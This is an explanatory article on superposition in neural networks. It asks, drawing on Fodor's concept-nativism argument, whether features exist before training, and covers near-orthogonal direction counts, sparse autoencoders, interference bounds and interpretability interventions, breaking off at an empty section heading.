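# Superposition and whether a neural network's features exist before training

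## What does it mean to ask whether features exist before training?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. People who look inside trained networks find parts that respond to recognizable properties of the input, such as a curve in an image or the presence of Korean text. They call these properties features. Many networks seem to represent more features than they have units, which is called superposition. This is possible because a space with many dimensions contains an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, so many features can share the space without much interference.

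Those directions exist before training, because they belong to a space that is fixed once someone chooses the network's size. So one can ask whether the network already had its features before training or whether training created them. The question has an older counterpart in the philosophy of mind, where Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a basic concept, because learning it would require already having it.

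### Layers, weights and training

A network consists of layers of units, often called neurons. A unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

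Suppose a layer has two units and receives the input (1, 0, 2). The first unit has weights (0.5, −1, 0.2), so its sum is 0.9 and it outputs 0.9. The second has weights (−0.3, 0.4, 0.1), so its sum is −0.1 and it outputs 0. The layer's activation vector for that input is the list of these outputs in order, (0.9, 0). The activation space of a layer with d units is R^d, the space of all its possible activation vectors. This space is a plane for two units and has thousands of dimensions for a layer of a large language model.

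The designer chooses the number of layers and units, and ordinary training changes only the weights. Before the first training step, a computer sets the weights at random, usually to small values. This random setting is called the initialization. Training then typically proceeds by gradient descent. The training program runs an example through the network, measures the error, calculates how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. For example, suppose a network with a single weight of 0.1 should turn the input 2 into the output 1. Its output is 0.2, so the squared error is 0.64. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is −3.2, so subtracting 0.05 times the slope raises the weight to 0.26. The output becomes 0.52 and the error falls to about 0.23. Real training repeats this process over many examples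 and weights.

The psychologist Timothy Rogers described a slightly richer case in the Cognitive Science Society's symposium transcript *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005). His small network received the name of one of eight animals and plants, along with a context such as "can" or "has", and had to activate the right properties, for example "fly" and "sing" for what a canary can do. With small random weights, it made nearly the same uninformative prediction for every item. During training, its internal vectors for animals separated from those for plants, then birds from fish, and finally the robin from the canary. The layer had the same number of units throughout. The question about features, in this small case, is whether the distinction between birds and fish was in some sense already there before training.

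### Directions and superposition

A direction in activation space is a unit vector, a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. To read an activation vector along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The activation vector (3, 4) gives 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and 0 along (0.8, −0.6). These two directions are orthogonal (at right angles), so a signal along one does not affect the reading along the other.

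Much research on the insides of networks rests on the hypothesis that features correspond to directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its direction. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as though gender had its own direction. The features are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, and only the step from feature values to activations is linear.

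A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions. A network that represents more than d features in that space must let some of their directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, so a reading of one feature picks up some signal from others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the smallest example. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. A readout that reports f₁ when h is positive and f₂ when h is negative is correct as long as at most one feature is present. If both are present, they cancel and the readout reports neither. If each feature is present independently on 5 percent of inputs, this failure happens on one input in 400. The readout has to be nonlinear to work this well, because no linear readout of h can account for more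 than half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can make a layer represent more features than it has dimensions. In one experiment, they trained a network to reconstruct five features of unequal importance from a two-dimensional layer, using a readout that ends in a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network represented four of them, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. The same directions were available in every run, and only the frequency of the features differed.

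Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, units that respond to several unrelated things, but the two are easy to confuse. If two features lie at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the axes of two units, both units respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. A network also need not represent as many features as it has room for. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a world with 10 million features and a layer with 10,000 units, where the network may represent only ten of the features.

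### Sparse autoencoders

In a toy model the experimenter knows the features in advance. In a real network nobody does, and one popular way to look for them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network trained to rebuild the activation vectors of the first from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is a latent. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the reconstruction as

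x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where x is the activation vector, b a constant vector, dᵢ the direction of latent i, and fᵢ(x) its strength, which the SAE computes with a weighted sum and a ReLU. Training lowers the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the total strength of the latents. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given input.

A simple example has three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and an SAE with one latent per direction. Each latent reads and writes along its own direction, and the constants are omitted. An activation vector of length 2 along one direction produces the readings 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and the remaining latent reconstructs the vector exactly. The SAE can therefore recover any one of the three features from two dimensions when it appears alone. But if all three are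 present with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, and no readout can distinguish this from an input with no features.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with a layer of 512 units, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They used 8 billion activation vectors to train several dictionaries, including one with 4,096 latents, and found a typical latent easier to interpret than a typical unit. They took no position on whether networks really are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, although similar features in different models led them to suspect "some existence beyond individual models". This uncertainty also affects the question about untrained networks, because it is hard to say whether features exist before training if we are unsure in what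 sense they exist afterwards.

### Fodor's circularity argument

The philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor held that thinking is computation over mental representations structured like sentences, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he asked what it could mean for such a mind to learn a concept.

Fodor began by distinguishing learning a concept from acquiring one in other ways. A blow to the head or futuristic surgery might leave a person with a new concept, but nobody would say the person had learned it, because nothing in the experience gave a reason for the result. Learning requires evidence that bears on the concept acquired. The only process Fodor could find that met this requirement was forming and testing hypotheses.

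Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, illustrate the next steps with an experiment of the kind Fodor discussed. A subject sorts cards into those that are "flurg" and those that are not, and the experimenter tells her after each card whether she was right. The flurg cards are the green ones. She may first guess that they are the ones with circles, then run into counterexamples and settle on green. But to form the hypothesis that flurg cards are green, and to notice that a given card supports it, she must already be able to think of things as green. So she had the concept GREEN all along (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals), and she learned only that "flurg" goes with it.

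Complex concepts avoid this problem. If flurg cards are those that are green or square, the subject can build the concept from GREEN, OR and SQUARE during the experiment and record her evidence in terms of those parts. A primitive concept is not composed of other concepts, so any hypothesis that expresses it must contain it. Testing that hypothesis therefore requires already having the concept, and if all learning is hypothesis testing, nobody can learn a primitive concept.

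Fodor also concluded that learning cannot increase a system's expressive power, the range of things it could represent with its existing resources. Assembling a complex concept does not extend that range, because the parts and the rules for combining them were already sufficient to express it. Only a new primitive would extend the range, and on his view learning cannot supply one. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) compare this to the programming language Python, in which no program can make the language able to express something it could not express before.

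This claim is weaker than the view that made Fodor notorious, on which even the concept CARBURETOR is innate. That view also requires most everyday concepts to be primitive, which Fodor defended at length only in 1981. At the 2005 symposium he called the argument itself unoriginal. He said Hume had taken it as obvious that primitive concepts are innate, and that most of the dispute had been over how many concepts are primitive. He also warned that an unlearned concept need not be innate, because experience might produce it by some process other than learning. One such process is triggering, in which experience causes someone to have a concept without giving any evidence for it.

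Several people at the symposium rejected the premise about hypothesis testing, which is the one that matters most for neural networks. The psychologist Jean Mandler thought it implausible for newborns, who do not yet have concepts in which to state a hypothesis. Rogers said that his network contained no explicit hypotheses, only predictions and small corrections to the weights. Fodor's defenders can answer that every possible setting of a network's weights can be treated as a hypothesis about how to get from inputs to outputs, and that training picks a setting that does well from a range that was there from the start. Rule and Piantadosi explain this answer before arguing against Fodor on other grounds.

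### From directions to nativism

The same argument works with directions in place of weights. The version below is a reconstruction and does not come from any one author. The closest published argument is Rule and Piantadosi's point about weights.

1. The features of a trained network are directions in its activation spaces. (Premise)
2. Every direction in those spaces exists at initialization, because the number of units fixes the space and training leaves that number alone. (Premise)
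3. So every feature of the trained network exists at initialization. (From 1 and 2)
4. Training cannot create what already exists. It can only select from it. (Premise)
5. So training selects among features and creates none. (From 3 and 4)
6. A network's features are its primitive concepts. (Premise)
7. So a network does not learn its primitive concepts, which is what concept nativism holds about minds. (From 5 and 6)

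The claim that all the directions exist at initialization is elementary geometry. The claim that features are primitive concepts is more doubtful, since concepts in Fodor's sense are building blocks of thoughts, and it is not clear that a curve detector in an image classifier is a building block of any thought. The opening claim, that features *are* directions, deserves the closest look because it has two readings.

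On one reading, "are" expresses identity, so a feature is just a unit vector. Statement 3 then follows directly. On the other reading, "are" is short for "are represented by". Elhage and colleagues use the longer form when they introduce the idea, describing features of the input that a network represents as directions in activation space. A feature is then a property of the input, such as "this word refers to a woman", and the direction is where a particular network encodes it. The direction exists at initialization, but that does not imply that the network encodes anything along it. Statement 3 follows on this reading only if we add the premise that the direction already encodes the property before training.

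A remark by Elhage and colleagues about word embeddings makes it hard to maintain the identity reading, on which a feature is a direction. If we apply an invertible linear transformation to all the word vectors and undo it in the weights that follow, the network behaves identically, but gender may now lie along a different direction. If gender is the same feature in both networks but its direction differs, the feature cannot simply be the direction. A defender could reply that the two networks have different features that play the same role, but most people who study networks don't use the word "feature" that way.

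"Having a concept" is ambiguous in a similar way. Sourabh Niyogi, who organized the 2005 symposium, pointed out that we can say a learner has only the concepts that her current theory of the world makes accessible, or every concept accessible from any theory she could ever reach. Only the first set grows as she learns. Niyogi thought the choice between them was "largely a matter of perspective", but Fodor disagreed.

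### What counts as a feature

The answer also depends on the definition of "feature", and researchers have not agreed on one. Elhage and colleagues discuss several definitions without committing to any.

If a feature is any function of the input, then a randomly initialized network is already full of features, since each of its units computes such a function. Training replaces those functions with others. Elhage and colleagues find this definition too permissive because it doesn't distinguish cat and car, which seem to be features, from "cat plus car", which seems to be a mixture of two.

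One could instead reserve the word "feature" for properties that people can understand, such as the presence of a dog's snout. Photographs contained snouts before anyone built a network, so this property exists before training, but whether an untrained network carries any information about it remains open. The drawback of this definition is that people may not yet understand some features. If AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on a chemical structure that no chemist had yet described, Elhage and colleagues would want to count that as a feature too.

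The working definition of a feature in *Toy Models of Superposition* is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves qualify because curve detectors appear in many capable vision models. The paper acknowledges that this is slightly circular. The definition also makes being a feature depend on what happens in other, larger networks, presumably after training. Curvature would therefore count as a feature even for a small, untrained network, but this would not tell us whether that network responds to curves.

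Bricken and colleagues use "feature" to mean a direction, specifically one of a basic set of meaningful directions from which more complex ones can be built. If the directions didn't have to be meaningful, all features in this sense would exist before training. Whether they do therefore depends on what makes a direction meaningful and whether any direction in a network with random weights meets that standard.

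These definitions combine three properties that it helps to name separately. Every unit vector in activation space is an *available* direction, whether or not the network encodes anything along it. A feature is *carried* if the earlier weights make it recoverable from the activations along some direction. A carried feature is *used* if later computation depends on it, so that changing the feature changes the output in the appropriate way.

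Shi and colleagues draw finer distinctions, with six levels of claim about a feature. Lower-level claims are that a layer encodes the feature, or that some readout recovers it to a stated accuracy. A higher-level claim is that changing the feature changes the network's behavior. Availability is not one of the levels, and when their survey counts candidate directions, they note that the count alone does not settle whether anything can be recovered along them. The argument from directions begins with availability, but its conclusion is only interesting if it concerns features that a network carries or uses. One can measure whether an untrained network already has any such features.

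## How many nearly orthogonal directions does an untrained network have?

A layer with d units can have at most d directions at right angles to one another. If the directions only have to be *nearly* at right angles, the maximum number grows exponentially with d. The proof is short and uses no facts about networks.

### Counting with random vectors

Two directions are nearly orthogonal if the cosine of the angle between them lies between −ε and ε, for some small tolerance ε. A tolerance of 0.1 allows angles from about 84 to 96 degrees, and 0.2 allows about 78 to 102 degrees.

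The proof picks directions at random and bounds the chance that any two of them are too close. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses vectors whose entries are each 1/√d or −1/√d, with a coin flip deciding the sign. The squares of the d entries add up to 1, so each vector is a unit vector. The cosine of two such vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and each of these d products is 1/d or −1/d with equal chance. Most of them cancel, so the sum is typically about 1/√d in size. For d = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. To reach a cosine of 0.1, two vectors would have to agree in about 2,253 of their 4,096 entries, while random vectors agree in 2,048 on average.

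Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, limits how often this happens:

P(|cosine| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2)

The same bound holds for unit vectors drawn evenly from all directions. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 2.6 in a billion.

A set of m vectors has m(m − 1)/2 pairs. By the union bound, the chance that at least one pair fails is no larger than the sum of the chances for each pair, so it is less than m² exp(−dε²/2). This bound equals 1 when m = exp(dε²/4), so the chance of failure is below 1 and a set of that size with no failing pairs must exist. The table gives the result for the widths of three language models listed in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025): the smallest GPT-2, the smallest of Meta's first LLaMA models, and GPT-3.

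| Dimensions | Directions guaranteed at ε = 0.1 | Directions guaranteed at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 7 | 2,200 |
| 4,096 | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 12,288 | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁵³ |

Tripling the width cubes the count, and so does multiplying the tolerance by √3.

These numbers are lower bounds, and the true maximum can be far higher. In 768 dimensions, the coordinate axes already give 768 exactly orthogonal directions, so a guarantee of seven adds no information. At a tolerance of 0.1, the formula guarantees more directions than there are axes only above roughly 3,200 dimensions. But it is easy to add nearly orthogonal directions to the axes by hand. Luisto's example is the vector whose 768 entries are all equal, which has a cosine of less than 0.04 with every axis.

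For most widths, nobody knows the maximum number of nearly orthogonal directions. Luisto compares areas on a sphere to get an upper limit of about 7 × 10⁷¹¹ for 4,096 dimensions at a tolerance of 0.1. But the same method gives about 10⁶¹⁸ for exactly orthogonal directions, and the correct number is 4,096, so the limit is of little use.

The guaranteed number of directions is also smaller if a random draw has to succeed reliably. A lemma in *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) uses the same proof with a larger safety margin. For 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, it gives only about 460 directions, but a random draw of that many has at most about a 1 in 3,700 chance of failing.

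### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma

People often attribute this count to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, a more general result about preserving distances between points. For any k points and any error ε between 0 and 1, if n is larger than 8 ln(k)/ε², some linear map into n dimensions multiplies the squared distance between any two of the points by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The bound on n does not depend on the original dimension. For example, a linear map can compress 10,000 images of a million pixels each from a million dimensions to about 7,400 while keeping every squared distance within 10 percent of its original value.

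To get nearly orthogonal directions from the lemma, we can apply it to the origin and N orthogonal unit vectors, compressing them from N dimensions to d. The lemma approximately preserves each vector's distance from the origin, which is its length, as well as the distances between vectors, so the angles between them stay close to 90 degrees. Since N can grow exponentially with d, this also proves that exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions fit in d dimensions.

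The lemma guarantees far fewer directions. Keeping cosines below ε requires keeping distances accurate to about ε/2, so the count is about exp(dε²/32) instead of exp(dε²/4). For 768 dimensions and a tolerance of one third, Luisto calculates that the lemma guarantees 13 directions. The direct argument guarantees about 1.8 billion. The lemma's bound is weaker because it holds for every possible arrangement of points, while we need only one arrangement with nearly orthogonal directions. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits Kainen and Kůrková with discovering exponentially large nearly orthogonal sets in 1993.

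### What the count leaves out

The count depends only on d and ε, so a layer with 4,096 units has the same count before and after training. The count would be the same even if every weight were zero and the network responded identically to every input. It also applies to lists of 4,096 numbers unrelated to networks, such as the temperatures at 4,096 weather stations. The proof doesn't associate any direction with a property of the input, so the result is the number of available directions rather than the number of features the network represents.

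The figure of 28,000 is the size of a set of directions in which every pair is nearly orthogonal. A layer with 4,096 units has infinitely many directions in total, just as a plane does. It also has infinitely many of these nearly orthogonal sets, because rotating a whole set leaves the angles within it unchanged, and none of them is geometrically special.

A random set of this kind almost certainly misses any direction chosen in advance. *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) shows that a given vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly orthogonal to almost all others. Suppose that someone picks one direction in 4,096 dimensions and then draws 28,000 more at random. The chance that even one of them has a cosine above 0.1 with the chosen direction is at most 28,000 times 2.6 in a billion, or about 7 in 100,000. So if "the features existed before training" means that their directions belonged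 to some definite collection of 28,000, the count does not supply that collection. If it means only that they lay somewhere in the continuum, it is true, but it is equally true of all the directions that never come to encode anything. (In a real network the final directions depend on the initial weights, so this calculation doesn't show how far training moves them.)

### The least possible interference

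The interference that comes with representing more features than dimensions has an exact lower bound. Suppose that F features have directions in d dimensions, with F larger than d. Each feature has a linear readout, scaled so that it reports 1 when its own feature is present with strength 1. The interference of feature j with feature i is what the readout for i reports when only j is present, also with strength 1. Averaged over all pairs, the squared interference is at least

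(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

Shi and colleagues give a short derivation for the case in which each readout reads along its feature's own direction, so the interferences are cosines. The cosines form an F-by-F table with ones on the diagonal. Because the directions lie in d dimensions, the table has at most d nonzero eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions), and these add up to F. The squared entries of the table have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when the d eigenvalues are equal, in which case it is F²/d. Subtracting the F ones on the diagonal and dividing by the F(F − 1) remaining entries gives the bound.

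For three directions in a plane, the bound is 1/4. Directions 120 degrees apart reach it, since the cosine between each pair is −1/2, and its square is 1/4. For 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.00023, which corresponds to a typical interference of 0.015 between two features.

### Random arrangements already reach the bound

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) show in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that we cannot conclude training found an efficient arrangement for a network's features just because they come close to this bound. For a given set of directions, they calculate the smallest average squared interference that any linear readout could achieve and divide it by the bound. A ratio of 1 means no other arrangement of the same size would allow less interference.

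The ratio depends only on how evenly the directions share the space. Each direction has a leverage between 0 and 1, which is roughly the share of a dimension it has to itself. The leverages add up to d, and the ratio equals 1 exactly when they are all the same. Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees have leverages of 2/3 each, so the ratio is 1. If two of the directions instead lie along the horizontal axis and the third lies along the vertical axis, the leverages are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and the ratio rises to 4/3.

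Random directions are spread almost evenly through the space, because the random draw favors no direction. Borobia and colleagues generated seven random sets, matched in size to published ones, and found ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. So an arrangement can reach the bound without encoding anything, and can even be useless for encoding. For example, if two of four features in a plane point the same way along one axis and the other two point the same way along the other axis, the ratio is exactly 1, but no readout could distinguish the features within each pair.

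They then measured 40 matrices released by other groups, from five families of models. Of these, 24 were the decoders of sparse autoencoders, whose columns are the directions of the latents, and 16 were weight matrices from inside a small language model. All 40 had higher ratios than the random sets of the same size, ranging from 1.0055 to 1.2018, so the learned directions were slightly worse for linear reading than random ones. The highest ratio belonged to an autoencoder for layer 17 of the language model Qwen3-8B, while one for the last layer of the same model had a ratio of only 1.0178. When enough features are active at once, at least one cannot be read by any linear rule with a threshold. The calculated number of active features at which this failure is certain was also 4 to 40 lower for the released matrices than for the random sets.

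Fitting an autoencoder might produce uneven directions whatever the model contains. To test this, Borobia and colleagues used two matched collections of autoencoders released by EleutherAI, one from the trained language model SmolLM2-135M and the other from a randomly initialized copy. Both collections used the same training recipe and data and covered the same ten layers. The ratios were between 1.0038 and 1.0065 for the random copy, while the trained model's ratio was higher in every layer and never below 1.0105. Most of the unevenness therefore depends on the weights that the model learned, although the random copy was still several times farther from the bound than random directions.

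Near-orthogonality is therefore not evidence of learning, because untrained arrangements almost always have it. Before training, for instance, the incoming weights of the next layer's units are themselves random vectors in the activation space. Trained arrangements can be nearly orthogonal too. Borobia and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task with twice as many features as units. Networks trained to minimize the fourth power of their errors had ratios of about 1.0002, even closer to the bound than untrained networks of the same size. With the usual squared error, the ratios were between 18 and 33. A ratio near 1 can occur with or without training, but chance almost never produces a ratio of 1.2 at these sizes, so a ratio far from 1 needs another explanation, which can be what the model has learned.

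The vectors that language models assign to words and word fragments also differ from random vectors. Luisto found that the cosine between pairs of them averaged 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions. Between random vectors of that width, cosines would average zero and typically be about 0.036 in size. In two other models of the same width, the average was 0.53 for DistilBERT and 0.02 for RoBERTa-base, so training does not always produce a large difference. Each of these vectors probably mixes many features, so they are weaker evidence about how features are arranged.

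The comparison with a randomly initialized model rests on a single pair, the only one Borobia and colleagues knew of. The measurements use only the decoder matrices, not activations. A latent that never becomes active still has a direction that affects the ratio, so two autoencoders that behave identically can have different ratios. A high ratio indicates only that the directions share the space unevenly, not what the network has learned.

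### Reading many features at once

The bare count also overstates how many features a layer can hold, because it only considers directions two at a time. Suppose that all pairs of directions are nearly orthogonal, and that ten features are present with strength 1, each with a cosine of 0.1 with the direction of an eleventh feature that is absent. A reading along the eleventh direction then gives 1, as if that feature were present.

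Garg and colleagues ask how many units a layer needs if fixed linear readouts must recover all of m features whenever at most k of them are active. The strengths lie between −1 and 1, and every reading must be accurate to within δ. It is enough to keep each cosine below δ/k, since k interfering features then contribute less than δ in total. Putting this smaller tolerance into the earlier formula gives a sufficient width of

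d = 4k² ln(m) / δ²

By this formula, a layer needs about 22,000 units to read a million features to within 0.5 when ten are active at once. Allowing twenty active features instead of ten quadruples the width to about 88,000, while going from a million features to a trillion only doubles it to 44,000. So a layer can hold exponentially many features, but only if few of them are active at once. For a layer with 4,096 units and ten active features, the guarantee drops from 28,000 directions to 13, fewer than the 4,096 that orthogonal axes could hold.

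A better arrangement of the directions would still need most of this width. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a large enough number of features, the width must grow at least in proportion to (k²/log k) log(m/k). This nearly matches the sufficient width, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it doesn't give the maximum number of features for a particular layer. Almost the same limit applies if the features are either present or absent and each readout only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout therefore doesn't help much.

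Other nonlinear methods can work with a smaller width. One finds the feature strengths with the smallest total that would explain the whole activation vector, and it requires a width proportional only to k log(m/k). But each unit in the next layer begins with a weighted sum, so it cannot do this search in one step.

All of these limits require success on every allowed input, including inputs where all the interference has the same sign. With random directions, the interference from ten active features usually cancels in part, and its typical size is about 0.05 in 4,096 dimensions. Shi and colleagues note that average accuracy can behave differently from the worst case, so if occasional errors are acceptable, a network might hold many more features than the guarantee allows.

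Features also don't need nearly orthogonal directions to be readable. An example similar to one by Garg and colleagues has a "cat" feature along (1, 0) and a "happy" feature along (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.8 between them. The readout (1, −4/3) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", while (0, 5/3) does the reverse. A readout only needs to be orthogonal to the directions of the *other* features. However, these readouts are longer than unit vectors, so they amplify any noise in the activations. If the directions and readouts must all have a length close to 1, the features can be read accurately only if their directions are nearly orthogonal.

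The theorems on linear reading assume that the activation vector already represents the features linearly. In an actual network, the weights before the layer have to produce that representation, and computing new features from stored ones takes additional width.

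## What separates an available direction from a feature the network uses?

A direction v is available whatever the weights are, but the weights before the layer determine whether it carries a feature. For v to carry a feature, some property of the input x must be recoverable from the dot product v·h(x), where h(x) is the activation vector that x produces.

Whether the network uses a feature also depends on the later weights, which must turn a change in the reading along the feature's direction, v, into the appropriate change in the output. If every unit in the next layer has weights orthogonal to v, nothing that layer computes depends on the reading, even if the reading tracks a property of the input perfectly.

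### Three inputs in two dimensions

Suppose a network has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which are never negative and usually zero. It maps them into a plane by assigning each input a unit vector wᵢ, so that h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃. Output i is ReLU(wᵢ·h), which should match xᵢ.

If the three vectors point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the ReLU removes the interference whenever only one input is active, as in the earlier example of a sparse autoencoder. At strength 1, input 1 alone gives the outputs (1, 0, 0), input 2 alone gives (0, 1, 0), and input 3 alone gives (0, 0, 1).

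Now suppose a random draw puts the vectors at 0, 40 and 200 degrees. Input 1 alone gives (1, 0.77, 0), so output 2 is strong even though input 2 is absent. Input 2 alone gives (0.77, 1, 0), which has the same problem in output 1. Only input 3 happens to come out correctly, as (0, 0, 1).

The direction at 120 degrees exists in both networks. In the evenly spaced network, the reading along it is −0.5x₁ + x₂ − 0.5x₃, so if the inputs appear one at a time, only input 2 produces a response after a ReLU. In the random network, the reading is −0.5x₁ + 0.17x₂ + 0.17x₃. Inputs 2 and 3 produce the same weak response, so this direction cannot distinguish them.

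The random network still carries input 2, but along a direction that none of its outputs uses. Along that direction, at 90 degrees, input 1 gives 0, input 2 gives 0.64 and input 3 gives −0.34. A ReLU and a rescaling would therefore recover input 2 exactly whenever only one input is active. To fix the output for input 2, training could change only the readout and leave w₁, w₂ and w₃ as they are.

As with the word embeddings, it also makes no difference to the behavior where in the space a feature lies. If we rotate the three vectors of the evenly spaced network by 90 degrees, along with the three readouts, every output stays the same for every input. But input 2 now lies at 210 degrees, and the direction at 120 degrees has nothing to do with it. (This freedom exists because nothing nonlinear happens to h itself. In a layer of ReLU units, each unit's axis matters, and a rotation would usually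 change the behavior.)

### Storing features and computing them

A layer can store exponentially many features if few of them are active at once, but it cannot compute nearly as many. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies features that are either present or absent, with at most two present in the input. One task is to rearrange m' features according to a given permutation. Another is to compute a given list of m' ANDs, each of which is true when two particular features are both present.

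A network can store m' features in as few as O(log m') units, meaning at most a constant times log m'. For certain families of tasks, computing m' features takes Ω(√(m' log m')) units and Ω(m' log m') parameters, where Ω means at least a constant times the expression in parentheses. Ignoring the constants and using base-2 logarithms, a million features take about 20 units to store, but about 4,500 units and 20 million parameters to compute.

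The omitted constants make a large difference. The formula from Garg and colleagues gives about 880 units for storing a million features when two are active and every reading must be accurate to within 0.5. The gap at this size is therefore closer to a factor of five than two hundred, but it widens quickly as the number of features grows. For a trillion features, storage doubles to about 1,800 units, while the bound for computation, still without its constant, rises above six million.

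The lower bound comes from counting permutations. Suppose one fixed architecture has to handle every permutation of the features, and only its weights determine which one it carries out. Three features have six permutations. If two permutations had the same weights, the network would do the same thing for both and be wrong for one. So there must be at least six settings of the weights, which takes at least three bits to specify. For a million features, specifying a permutation takes about 18.5 million bits. A layer with n units that reads from another n units has n² weights, so if the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, n must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of bits needed to specify a permutation. For a million features, a single layer with one bit per weight needs at least about 4,300 units.

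Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that fail on a fixed fraction (less than half) of inputs. They also construct networks that come close to the bound. In the basic construction for the ANDs, each output has its own random set of units, each with a bias of −1. Each of the output's two inputs, when present, adds 1 to every unit in the set. A unit then receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if both inputs are present, and zero or less otherwise. The sets overlap a little, so a further step averages over each set, and a threshold removes the remaining interference.

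All of these permutations use the same activation space with the same available directions. Which permutation a network carries out depends entirely on its weights, so the directions alone cannot determine what it computes.

As Shi and colleagues point out, the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in a family, so it does not limit how many features a particular network can compute. A single specialized task can need far less. Leaving every feature in its place, for example, requires no task-specific information. A trained language model computes one function, which might require little of this information or a lot.

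### Levels of claims about a feature

Each of the six levels of claims that Shi and colleagues distinguish needs its own evidence.

| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some readout of the layer predicts the feature better than a guess made without the layer |
| 2. Accessibility | A readout of a stated type recovers the feature to a stated accuracy |
| 3. Identification | The feature's direction can be recovered from a sample of activations |
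| 4. Functional substitution | Replacing the activations with their reconstruction from features preserves the network's behavior |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes the behavior through the claimed pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts effects inside the network and in its behavior that it was not fitted to |

One level does not always imply another. For example, a readout can recover a feature's value even when the data do not determine the underlying directions, and a substitute can preserve the network's behavior without reproducing the original computation.

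Carrying a feature corresponds roughly to the first two levels. When only one input is active at a time, the random network from the example meets both for input 2. It also meets the third, because all its activations lie along three rays that anyone could identify from a sample. It meets the fourth because a reconstruction from those rays would preserve the network's outputs, including the wrong ones. The claim that input 2 controls only output 2 fails at the fifth level, because raising input 2 also raises output 1.

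However, a more accurate claim could pass all six levels, namely that input 2 raises output 2 by its full strength and output 1 by 77 percent of it. The levels are for grading claims about what a network does, and even in a network with random weights, almost any change in the activations affects the output somehow. A used feature therefore has to change the output in the *appropriate* way, which depends on the task.

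Shi and colleagues also warn that a probe can read a feature the network doesn't use, since probes can succeed on functions that random layers happen to compute. Researchers have to intervene on the feature to find out whether the network uses it.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Researchers commonly intervene on a direction in three ways. Ablation sets an activation vector's component along the direction to zero or to its average across inputs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the vector. Patching replaces the component with the one from another input, so that the network continues as if this one aspect of the input had been different.

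Ablation, steering and patching all give sensible results in the evenly spaced network. When only input 2 is active, ablating the direction at 120 degrees changes the outputs from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 0). When no input is active, steering along that direction by 1 gives (0, 1, 0), and so does patching in the reading along it from a run where only input 2 is active.

But the same ablation also has an effect when only input 1 is active. Interference then produces a reading of −0.5 along input 2's direction, at 120 degrees, and removing it lowers output 1 from 1 to 0.75. In the random network, the ablation changes the outputs for input 1 from (1, 0.77, 0) to (0.75, 0.85, 0), although no input has its direction at 120 degrees. An effect on the output is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a feature of its own.

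Steering shows that later weights respond to a direction, but not that any input changes the activation along that direction.

### Dormant directions

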